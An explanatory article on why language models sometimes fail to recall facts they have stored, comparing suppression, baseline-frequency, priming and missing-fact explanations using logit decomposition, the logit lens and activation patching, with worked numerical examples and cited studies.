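# Competing explanations of factual recall failures in language models

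## How a language model produces one answer

In factual recall, a language model produces a fact that it learned in training and that is not in the prompt. Researchers can test this with an unfinished sentence such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", which the model continues with "California" if it recalls the fact. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, gave this sentence to Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's seven-billion-parameter chat model, and it assigned "California" a probability of 96.3%. (Their prompt also forbade the irrelevant word "floor".) The second most likely answer appears to be "San Francisco", which became the most likely when they changed the prompt in a way that made "California" less likely.

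Language models also get such questions wrong. Some of these errors are odd because the same model answers correctly when the question is reworded or when the model is allowed to reason first. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which disagree about where the process from prompt to answer fails. Comparing them requires understanding that process.

### From scores to a word

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. "San Francisco" normally takes more than one token, so which of the two answers the model gives depends on whether it produces "California" or "San" first. Most work on recall examines only this first token.

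For every token $v$ in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit $z_v$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their tokens' probabilities. The selection margin is the correct answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival. Under greedy choice, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so it answers correctly exactly when the margin is positive. Many deployed systems instead sample a token at random in proportion to its probability. A sampled answer can be wrong even when the margin is positive, so one wrong sample is weak evidence of a recall failure.

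Probability is a poor scale for measuring how hard something pushes an answer up or down. A better one is log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting the softmax formula into it gives, for an answer $a$,

$$\ln\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} = z_a - \ln\sum_{v\neq a} e^{z_v}$$

so that adding $c$ to the answer's logit, with the others fixed, raises its log-odds by exactly $c$. "California" at 96.3% has log-odds of about 3.26. Take 2 off its logit and the probability falls to about 78%; take off another 2 and it falls to about 32%. The two pushes are equal, but one costs 18 percentage points and the other 46. Near the ends of the scale the distortion is worse. Wang and colleagues point out that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.22 units of logit, for a change of less than one percentage point.

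Log-odds compare the answer's probability with the combined probability of all other tokens, while the selection margin compares it only with that of the most likely other token. The margin is therefore never smaller than the log-odds, and an answer with a probability of 32% can still rank first if every other token is below 32%.

### Where the scores come from

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream and stress that it is only the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Because layers add to this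 sum and never overwrite it, a later layer can remove what an earlier one put in only by adding the negative. This matters for the discussion of suppression.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the last token weighs the earlier tokens, mixes their vectors according to those weights, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the last position. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which are small networks of artificial neurons) work on each position separately. With $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a$ and $m$ for the outputs of attention and MLP,

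$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The next token depends on the final vector at the last position. The model normalises that vector, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix is the output map: it holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Writing out the whole sum gives

$$z = W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)$$

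where each $r_i$ is the output of one component at the last position. In Llama-2-7b-chat the sum has 1,057 terms: the original token vector, 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers) and 32 MLP layers.

Each logit is thus an inner product between the normalised final state $h$ and one token's unembedding vector. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, split it in two:

$$z_v = \langle h, u_v\rangle \, \lVert W_U[v]\rVert$$

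Here $u_v$ is the token's unembedding vector scaled to length one. The inner product $\langle h, u_v\rangle$ is the token's support, which measures how strongly the final state points towards the token. The second factor, the length of the token's unembedding vector, is the same for every prompt, so a given token's score changes between prompts only when its support changes. The unembedding vectors of two tokens are usually not orthogonal, so a change to the final state that increases support for "California" will usually also shift the score of "San".

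Much of the disagreement about recall failures stems from this sum. The model fails to answer "California" when the logit of "California" is lower than that of "San", and each logit is the sum of over a thousand contributions. A head that raises the logit of "San" by 2 changes the difference between the two logits by the same amount as a head that lowers the logit of "California" by 2.

### The three-step account of recall

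The equations do not specify where the fact enters the computation. The usual explanation dates from 2022 and 2023 and is based on studies of models that are small by today's standards.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the next word should be "Seattle". They ran the model normally, then again with random noise added to the token vectors of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In further runs, they kept the noise but reset a single internal state to its value from the normal run. Resetting the state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the outputs of MLP layers recovered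 up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They hypothesized that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject once its name is complete, and that attention later copies the result to the last token.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues refined this into three steps by studying GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. One of their prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

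1. **Enrichment.** Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. When Geva and colleagues decoded that vector in the upper layers, close to half of its 50 highest-scoring tokens were words that Wikipedia associates with the subject. Switching off ten consecutive MLP layers early in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%. Switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
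2. **The relation arrives.** Information from the other words ("is owned by") reaches the last position. Blocking this flow lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%, and the layers where it mattered came before those where the subject's information moved.
3. **Extraction.** Attention in the upper layers takes the requested attribute from the enriched subject and writes it to the last position. Blocking attention to the subject at this stage lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the queries in GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer had the final answer as its top token, against 31.3% for MLP layers.

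At the subject's own position, just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention does a good deal of selecting. A strong rival to the answer can be another true fact about the subject. In the bridge example, enrichment would presumably add both "California" and "San Francisco" to the token "Bridge", since both are true of the bridge, and only the words "in the state of" make "California" the right answer.

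Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their account explains how recall succeeds and leaves open where it breaks down. Later work has revised parts of that account. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, report that attention heads carry the subject ("France") to the last position and a deep MLP layer turns it into the answer ("Paris"), although they also found a head that does part of the conversion. The role of each component also seems to depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but finds factual associations concentrated more in attention in models based on Qwen, a family from Alibaba. The broad outline, in which information builds up at the subject and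 then moves to the end of the prompt, has held up better than the assignment of each step to one kind of component.

### Three tools for looking inside

**The logit lens** applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there. This gives a ranking of possible next tokens at each layer. Lv and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, using prompts of the form "As we all know, the capital of X is". At the last position, the country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital's name overtook it at layer 10. The readings are approximate, especially in early layers.

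**Direct logit attribution** splits a token's final logit into contributions from the model's components. Because the final state is a sum of component outputs, the inner product of one component's output with the token's unembedding vector gives that component's direct contribution to the logit. Subtracting its contributions to two tokens' logits gives its contribution to the margin between them. For example, a hypothetical head that adds 2.0 to the logit for "California" and 0.5 to the logit for "San" contributes 1.5 to the margin. A head that leaves "California" unchanged and lowers "San" by 1.5 contributes the same amount, so one should also look at the two logits separately. The split is exact only if the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed, because that scale depends on all the components together. It also omits a component's indirect effects, which come from changing the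 input of later components.

**Activation patching** replaces an internal activation with its value from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves, say, the output of one MLP layer. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites that layer's output with the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer shows which layers carry the difference between the two landmarks. It does not show which layers carry what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that both ask for a place.

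Patching a clean activation into a damaged run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching a damaged activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. If an answer requires two components at once, restoring only one does nothing, but damaging either one disrupts the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer, and damaging only one does nothing. Ablation, a cruder method, overwrites an activation with zeros or its average value.

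The logit lens and direct logit attribution only analyze a completed run, while activation patching and ablation intervene by changing a value and computing the rest of the run from it. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) shows that information can be decodable at a position without the model using it there. In Google's Gemma-3-4B-it, given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the word "Texas" is decodable both at "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the last token. Over 40 pairs of such prompts, swapping the state for another one at the city's position made the model name the new state's capital 92% of the time. The same swap at the last token did so at most 8% of the time.

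### Recall failure and encoding failure

Suppose a model completes the sentence about the bridge with "San Francisco". Its selection margin is negative, as it is for every wrong greedy answer, so the margin doesn't show whether the model has stored the fact. A wrong answer is an encoding failure if it occurs because training never stored the fact, and a recall failure if another test shows that the model has stored it.

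Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, illustrate the difference with the question "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model may fail to name Oasis and yet answer correctly when someone asks where Oasis played their first gig. The link between band and club is then in the model, and the question approaches it from the wrong side. To test for storage more systematically, they show the model a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the fact and have it complete the sentence, or they put a direct question after the same passage. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are correct. By this test the strongest models they examined had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, so for them storage can explain only a small part of the errors. (They reserve "recall failure" for facts that stay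 out of reach even when the model reasons before answering. The wider definition above suits single answers better.)

Passing such a test is fairly good evidence that the model has the fact, but a model that had stored only the bridge's city could still work out the state. Calderon and colleagues rule out step-by-step reasoning in their storage test for this sort of reason. Failing is weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact, because another cue might still have brought it out. What a result shows also depends on the kind of test. Ruscio and Thompson look for the correct token in the model's intermediate layers instead of in its answers to other prompts, and they describe a positive result as what a particular decoder can extract, without calling it knowledge.

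## The competing explanations and what each predicts

A storage test can show that a wrong answer is a recall failure, but not what caused it. Suppose a model has stored that the Golden Gate Bridge is in California, but still answers "San Francisco" when prompted for the state. Researchers don't always use terms consistently when explaining errors like this. For example, "suppression" sometimes means that a component lowers the correct answer's score, and sometimes only that another answer scored higher.

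### The explanations

Strictly speaking, suppression means that the model computes enough support for "California" to answer correctly, but some component then lowers that answer's logit enough to make the model answer incorrectly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) make this kind of claim about a different task, counting how often a letter occurs in a word. They argue that the early and middle layers contain the right count and that a few components in the last layers weaken it.

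A component can also help the correct answer by suppressing a wrong candidate. When GPT-2 small reads "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers may favour a second "love" because the word is already in the prompt. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found an attention head that counteracts this. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. Suppressing the runner-up therefore explains an error only when the runner-up is the correct answer. When the runner-up is wrong, an error can arise because the suppression is too weak.

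Baseline preference is an advantage that one answer has across many prompts, for instance because its token is common. "San" begins the names of many places, so it might outscore "California" on the average prompt. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports a related effect in models trained from scratch on artificial data, where more frequent facts tended to win out over less frequent ones. The paper describes the rarer facts as suppressed, but more frequent facts can have an advantage without any component lowering the scores of the rarer ones.

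The final state may also point towards "California" more weakly than it points towards answers the model gets right, even though nothing suppresses "California" and no rival has an unusual advantage. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, distinguish two ways this could happen. They decoded the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject and checked whether the correct answer ever reached the top 1% of the vocabulary. If it did not, they attributed the error to the enrichment step, and if it did, to the later extraction step. By this criterion, extraction accounted for 78% of errors in Llama-2 but only 33% in GPT-J. These two categories don't correspond exactly to the explanations here. An enrichment error could mean that the model never stored the fact. In extraction errors, the subject often had a stronger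 association with the wrong answer than with the right one, which is as much an advantage for the rival as a weakness of the right answer.

The priming explanation is that the prompt mentions a rival answer, or something related to it, and this raises the rival's score. The mention doesn't have to be relevant to the question. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before a question and found that the word's logit went up.

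Finally, the model may never have stored the fact. It still has to output something, and its answer will then depend on frequency, a mention in the prompt or the type of answer the question calls for. Calderon and colleagues suggest more training data or a larger model for missing facts, and further training after pre-training for recall failures.

### Two meanings of "a stronger prior"

People paraphrase several of these explanations as "the model has a stronger prior for the other answer". "Prior" here can mean either the baseline preference, which is an average over many prompts, or the answer's unconstrained probability, which is its probability on this particular prompt without any ban or misleading context.

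*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) uses the unconstrained probability. On one of its prompts, "The chemical symbol for gold is", a model that knows the answer will give "Au" a high probability, although "Au" is presumably unlikely on the average prompt. The word "The" is common everywhere but nearly useless as an answer to this question.

The unconstrained probability of an answer already reflects information the model has stored about the fact, so a high probability for the correct answer is a sign of good recall. It causes "failure" only in experiments like Rana's, where the instruction forbids the correct word and saying it counts as the error. In ordinary recall, the concern is a high baseline probability for a competing wrong answer. Evidence that strong priors overcome bans therefore doesn't show that baseline preferences cause factual errors.

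### Splitting the selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson make the baseline preference precise by splitting the selection margin in two. With $a$ for the first token of the correct answer and $r$ for its strongest rival, the margin is $M = z_a - z_r$. They count as rivals only tokens that contain a letter or a digit, so that a line break can't be one. Now average the normalised final state $h$ over a set of reference prompts, call the average $\bar h$, and write the state on the present prompt as $h = \bar h + \Delta h$. Each logit becomes a baseline term plus a prompt-specific term:

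$$z_v = \underbrace{\langle \bar h, W_U[v]\rangle}_{B_v} + \underbrace{\langle \Delta h, W_U[v]\rangle}_{C_v}$$

and so does the margin:

$$M = (B_a - B_r) + (C_a - C_r)$$

The split is exact because the logits are linear in $h$. Suppose "California", the right answer, has a logit of 12, with 3 from the baseline and 9 from the prompt, while "San" has a logit of 13, with 5 from the baseline and 8 from the prompt. The margin is −1, to which the baseline contributes −2 and the prompt +1. The prompt raises the right answer more than the wrong one, but not by enough to offset the baseline. If the baseline and prompt parts were instead 5 and 7 for "California" and 4 and 9 for "San", the margin would still be −1, but the error would come from the prompt, which would contribute −2 and outweigh the baseline's +1.

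In eight models with between one and eight billion parameters, Ruscio and Thompson found that the baseline term favoured the wrong answer in 67 to 82% of failures. Baseline logits also correlated with the logarithm of token frequency, at about 0.5 to 0.57. The percentages are weaker support for the baseline explanation than they appear, because some of the effect comes from how the comparison works. The wrong answer is by definition the highest-scoring alternative in the whole vocabulary, and a high baseline makes a token more likely to score highest. To judge the percentages, one would want the same measurement for questions that the models answer correctly.

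The size of the baseline preference also depends partly on which reference prompts the researcher chooses. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average baseline margin on failures was −1.83 when Ruscio and Thompson averaged over their 500 test questions and −1.07 when they averaged over neutral lines from Wikipedia. The sign stayed the same in every model. The baseline is an average of states that the model reaches after reading many prompts, so it should not be read as a preference the model has before it reads the prompt.

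Suppression can contribute to either term in this equation. A head that lowers the logit for "California" on every prompt contributes to the baseline, and a head that lowers it only on this prompt contributes to the prompt-specific term. The equation splits the margin into these two terms, while direct logit attribution splits the same margin by component. An error can therefore be due to both a baseline preference and suppression.

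### Why the output alone cannot decide

A model with only three candidate answers might assign a logit of 2 to both the correct answer and a runner-up, and 0 to the third. The correct answer can become the top candidate in several ways.

| Change | Logits (correct, runner-up, third) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| Lower the runner-up by 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
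| Raise the correct answer by 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| Lower both rivals by 2 | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |

Lowering the runner-up's logit and raising the correct answer's logit both give a margin of 2 between them, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. The two changes differ in their effect on the third candidate, whose probability rises when the runner-up's logit falls and falls when the correct answer's logit rises. The log-odds of the correct answer against all other candidates therefore rise by 2 when its own logit rises by 2, but only by about 1.43 when the runner-up's logit falls by 2.

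Lowering both rivals, by contrast, gives the same probabilities as raising the correct answer. Lowering the rivals by 2 gives logits of 2, 0 and −2, while raising the correct answer by 2 gives 4, 2 and 0. These differ only by 2 in every logit, and subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The same holds for a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, where lowering one token's logit by 2 gives the same probabilities as raising every other token's logit by 2.

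The example works the same way for errors. Starting from the tie, lowering the correct answer by 2 gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and raising the runner-up by 2 gives 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02. Someone who knows the starting point can tell these apart by the third candidate's probability, but the output of a single run doesn't reveal the starting point. The probabilities 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11 could come from a tie at the top, after which a component suppressed the correct answer. They could also come from three equal candidates, one of which gained 2 because it is a common token or because the prompt mentions it. In that second case, the correct answer is level with an arbitrary third candidate, as expected if the model had never stored the fact.

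Comparing two runs is more informative. If only the correct answer's logit falls between them, the other candidates keep their order and the old runner-up becomes the top answer. Wang and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they forbade the correct answer. If the prompt instead primes a rival, that rival can rank first even if it was far down the list before. The effects of real components are less clear-cut, since most change many logits at once.

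### Suppression relative to what?

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so we can interpret "this component lowers the correct answer's logit" as a claim about the output only if we know the comparison. Papers use different comparisons, and some of their measures don't isolate suppression.

Datta and colleagues quantify suppression as the probability of the model's actual answer minus the probability of the correct one. In the three-candidate example, this gap is 0.68 when the correct answer loses 2 and 0.75 when the runner-up gains 2, so it is larger when nothing has pushed the correct answer down. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use "target token suppression" for the finding that the correct answer ranks far down the vocabulary when Mistral-7B is confidently wrong. Suppression could explain the low rank, but so could other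 tokens overtaking the correct answer or the model lacking the fact.

Comparing a logit with the average logit of the candidates is better, because a constant added to every logit cancels. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does this for questions with four options. If a component lowers the three wrong options by 2 each, the average falls by 1.5, so the correct option gains 1.5 relative to it. If the component instead raises the correct option by 2, the average rises by 0.5, and the correct option again gains 1.5. The two cases get the same score, which is right because they produce the same output. Over a whole vocabulary, changing one token's logit barely moves the average, so a fall relative to the average is close to what people ordinarily mean by suppression.

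The comparison should use logits, not probabilities. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, notes that a component can give an option a clearly below-average logit, but this difference can disappear after softmax because average and below-average options both get probabilities near zero.

The margin between two candidates is a narrower comparison. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, it cancels anything that raises both equally, such as a component that promotes all place names when the question asks for a place. This helps in explaining why "San" beat "California", but not in determining whether a component suppressed either of them.

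McDougall and colleagues compared the head with itself by replacing its output with its average output and measuring what changed. Suppression then means that the head lowers a token more on this prompt than it usually does. A head that lowered the token equally on all prompts would show no effect, because its average output would lower the token just as much. Rana compares the same question with and without the ban, which measures how the instruction changes the answer but doesn't identify the component responsible. No single reference point suits every purpose, but a claim of suppression is hard to test without one.

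### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict about interventions. Four interventions are obvious, though each has complications: removing the suspected suppressor, removing the baseline preference, adding support for the correct answer, and taking a mention out of the prompt.

When a researcher removes a component, later parts of the network can compensate. McDougall and colleagues studied this effect, called self-repair. If an earlier head no longer promotes a word, for example, a later head that suppresses promoted words stops lowering that word's score. So a component may be important even if removing it has little effect.

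Ranking the candidates by the prompt-specific term $C_v$ alone removes the baseline preference. Ruscio and Thompson instead remove the direction in the final state associated with token frequency, which takes out only the part of the baseline that lies along that direction. If this edit doesn't restore the right answer, another kind of baseline preference could still be responsible.

Adding support is the least informative of the four because it works under every explanation. The researcher is supplying the answer, so enough support for "California" will make the model say it whether the original problem was a suppressor, a common rival, a mention in the prompt or a missing fact. It can still be informative to measure how much support is needed and whether the rival stays ahead after a moderate amount.

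Deleting a mention from a prompt also removes any effect of simply having extra text there. In most of the models that Niu and colleagues tested, even adding an irrelevant sentence or a random word slightly lowered the correct answer's logit, so a fair test would replace the mention with other text instead of just deleting it. A mention can also both raise a word's score through priming and lower it through copy suppression, in which case removing the mention reveals only the net effect. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), small models that could rarely produce certain facts still preferred the correct answer to a random wrong one at least half the time, provided the prompt didn't mention the wrong one. Guessing between two options would also be right half the time, so the weakest of these results fit a missing fact just as well.

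Most of the explanations can be true together. Suppose the baseline preference contributes −2 to the margin, a suppressing head another −2, and everything else +3. The margin is −1, so the model answers wrongly. Removing either the baseline preference or the head raises the margin to +1 and corrects the answer. Two research groups could each run one of these experiments and report having found the cause, although both factors were necessary for the error. Priming could add another negative term. The missing fact is the exception, because a model can't both have and lack the same fact. Even when the fact is missing, a baseline preference or a mention can determine which wrong answer the model gives.

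The table assumes that a single explanation accounts for the whole of the negative margin.

| Explanation of the error | Remove the suspected suppressor | Remove the baseline preference | Add support for the correct answer | Take the mention out of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A component suppresses the correct answer | Correct answer returns; other candidates keep their order | Little change | Correct answer returns once support outweighs the suppression | Correct answer returns only if the mention triggered the suppressor |
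| Suppression of a wrong rival is too weak | Rival gains further | Little change | Correct answer returns once support outweighs the rival's lead | Rival falls if the mention was raising it |
| Baseline preference for a rival | No recovery | Correct answer returns | Correct answer returns once support outweighs the baseline gap | No recovery |
| Too little support for the correct answer | No recovery | Little change | Correct answer returns | No recovery |
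| The prompt primes a rival | No recovery | Little change | Correct answer returns once support outweighs the priming | Correct answer returns |
| The model never stored the fact | At most a different guess | At most a different guess | Correct answer appears, because the edit supplies it | At most a different guess |

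## Reading the answer layer by layer

The interventions in the table above all change the model's computation. A simpler test is to use the logit lens to track the candidate answers through one ordinary run. If the model computes enough support for "California" and a later component removes it, "California" should lead at some middle layer and then fall behind. If the model never stored the fact, "California" should not lead at any layer, except by chance. If the failure comes from a baseline preference or a primed rival, "California" may rise as usual while another answer rises further. These curves are hard to tell apart in practice, partly because the correct answer often loses probability in the last layers even when the model recalls it.

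### How a capital emerges in GPT-2

Lv and colleagues combined 15 prompt templates with 15 countries and averaged the lens readings over the resulting 225 prompts. In GPT-2 small (layers 0 to 11), the capital overtakes the country at layer 10. The same stages are less distinct in larger models. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the capital moves slightly ahead at layer 22, but the two names stay close until layer 27. It is therefore normal for a wrong answer to rank first at a middle layer during successful recall.

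Changing the prompt from "the capital of France is" to "France's capital is" lowered the country's probability at layer 9 from as much as 50% to about 5%, and "located" became the top token on almost all prompts. Putting one or two solved examples before the question removed the difference. So when a capital has a low probability, the rest may have gone to words that continue the sentence differently rather than to other capitals.

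In the last layer, the country and the capital both lose probability. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had earlier described the end of the network as a saturation phase, in which the capital keeps its first place. Lv and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier work's use of rank, since the capital can stay in first place while its probability falls.

### Two steps in the last layer

Two attention heads near the end of GPT-2 small work against the correct answer. When Lv and colleagues removed the country's identity from these heads' outputs, the country's probability recovered slightly at layer 10, but the capital's stayed low. The heads mainly lower the country's probability, as copy suppression would predict for a name that is already in the prompt, and the fall in the capital's probability has two other sources.

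The first is the layer's other attention heads. Most heads in layer 11 attend to the first token of the prompt, a pattern that researchers usually read as inactivity. But these heads still write to the last position, and several of them copy information from the first token that favours frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which lowers the capital's probability. To test this, Lv and colleagues masked the attention so that the heads could attend only to the last position. The capital's probability after the attention step rose from 13.41% to 31.68%.

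The second source is the MLP. Lv and colleagues approximated its output $m$ by a linear regression,

$$m \approx b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r r$$

where $a_h$ are the outputs of the layer's heads and $r$ is the residual stream entering the layer. Each weight $w$ is a single number that indicates how far the MLP amplifies or cancels that input. The vector $b$ is what the MLP adds on every prompt. They compared $b$ with an "average" token,

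$$\bar u = \sum_v f_v\, W_U[v]$$

where $f_v$ is the relative frequency of token $v$ in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The two vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.933 (1 would mean exactly the same direction).

Without any intervention, GPT-2 small gave the capital a final probability of 5.53%. The attention mask raised this to 15.51%, and subtracting $b$ as well raised it to 25.93%. Each step added about 10 percentage points, but in log-odds the mask added about 1.1 and the subtraction about 0.65, so the mask seems to matter more. Together they multiplied the odds of the capital by about six.

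This mechanism is suppression and a frequency preference at once. If we hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed, adding $c$ times the average token to the final state changes the logit of the capital $a$, relative to that of a common token $t$, by

$$c\,\langle \bar u,\; W_U[a]-W_U[t]\rangle$$

This is negative if the average token points more towards $t$ than towards $a$, as expected when $t$ is frequent. In that case, the MLP suppresses "Paris" relative to "the". But because $b$ is the same on every prompt, its effect belongs to the baseline term of the selection margin, where it favours frequent tokens.

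This mechanism can make a model continue with a word like "not" instead of a city, but it is unlikely to make the model name the wrong city unless that city's first token is much more common than the correct city's. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 10, "not" 9 and "Lyon" 8, and the last layer adds 2 to "not" and nothing to the cities. The model now continues with "not", but "Paris" is still 2 ahead of "Lyon". GPT-2 small does tend to continue "The capital of X is" with "not". Lv and colleagues measured the probability of the correct capital, so we can't infer from their result how many wrong answers the intervention would correct.

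They call the mechanism "anti-overconfidence" and suggest that models learn it because training penalises confident mistakes heavily. The evidence for the MLP step is weaker than for the attention step. They tested the link with the average token only in GPT-2 models and call it anecdotal. In GPT-2 medium and large, the relevant part of $b$ points from the capital towards the average token, with cosine similarities of 0.976 and 0.661, but in GPT-2 small this alignment is weak. In Llama-2-7B, the last layer's attention heads increase support for the correct answer overall, and only the MLP reduces it. The model's final probability for the capital was 29.11%, compared with 76.60% in the chat version, so further training on dialogue may weaken the effect.

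### The order in which candidates settle

In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) followed the ranks of several candidate tokens at once by applying the logit lens to GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens of news text. They count a place in the ranking as settled at the layer after which the token holding it no longer changes. First place tended to settle first, then second, then third. They considered only predictions whose top token settled in the first 85% of the layers, which left later layers for observing the other places.

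The order is only a tendency. The rank correlation between the actual order and a perfect one averaged 0.187 on a scale from −1 to 1, and it was positive for 67% of predictions. The measure counts ties as disagreements, which lowers the correlation. The same tendency appeared more weakly in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, with an average of 0.082.

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model treats each place in the ranking as a separate task and moves on when it has finished one. In support, a simple classifier predicted from a layer's state which place was still open, with 91.4% accuracy against 20% by chance. They also took a state from a run in which first place had settled and copied it into another run with the same top token, where first place often settled immediately. The order may also have a simpler explanation. If the leading candidate is far ahead and the others are close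 together, small late changes will reshuffle the lower places without affecting the first, which could happen in an untrained network too.

This order implies that second place is often still undecided after first place has settled. If something lowers the winner in the last few layers, the token that replaces it may not be the one that was second in the middle of the network. When GPT-2 XL's top token was wrong, the runner-up was right 31.99% of the time if second place had settled at least seven layers before the output, but only 17.14% of the time if the last layer determined it. A runner-up that settled early is therefore a better sign that the model has the answer, at least for predicting the next word of a news story. Neither figure suggests that the runner-up was being suppressed, since a token can stay in second place for many layers simply because the winner has more support.

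### Claims that late layers override a correct answer

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) make the most direct claim of a late override in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, preceded by up to 40 examples with systematically wrong labels. In the early layers, the lens readings were about as accurate with wrong labels as with correct ones. After a "critical layer", around layer 13 or 14 of 28 in GPT-J, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with wrong ones.

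They then removed the late layers. Averaged over 14 datasets, this raised GPT-J's accuracy after examples with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing only the late attention heads raised it to 47.6%, while removing only the late MLPs raised it to 38.0%. Some of these heads attend to the wrong labels of similar examples and copy them. So the override works largely by promoting a wrong answer that the prompt contains, which is priming, even though the curve for the correct answer looks like suppression. The effect varies between models, and in GPT-NeoX removing the late heads slightly reduced accuracy after examples with wrong labels. The tasks also involved choosing labels from a short list, which is quite different from recalling a fact.

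Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied actual recall failures. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat for each fact in several wordings and kept the facts it got right with one wording and wrong with another. For example, it correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when asked "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" it replied that this was not clear. They then followed the correct answer's first token through the layers with both the successful and the failed wording.

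If late override caused most failures, the correct answer should often rank first in the middle layers of failed runs. Averaged over types of fact, the share of prompts on which it ranked first before the output peaked at 31% in failed runs and 78% in successful ones. The share on which it ranked in the top five peaked at 57% and 93%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because the model never extracts the fact in the middle layers, although in some runs the answer appears at the usual point and then fades. This broadly agrees with Ruscio and Thompson, who could decode the answer in 23 to 42% of failures with the same lens. Too little support is therefore the better explanation for most of these errors, though late suppression may explain a minority. However, only about half of the errors that Jiang and colleagues sorted by hand named a wrong entity. The rest were evasive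 or irrelevant, so no wrong fact was competing with the right one.

Even in the runs where the answer fades, "suppressed" may be too strong a word. The answer's probability may have fallen only because another token's logit rose. If the answer's own logit fell, the cause could still be more general. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers in several model families partly cancel what the previous layer added. This could explain why an answer rises at one layer and loses some of the gain at the next, even if no component acts against that answer in particular.

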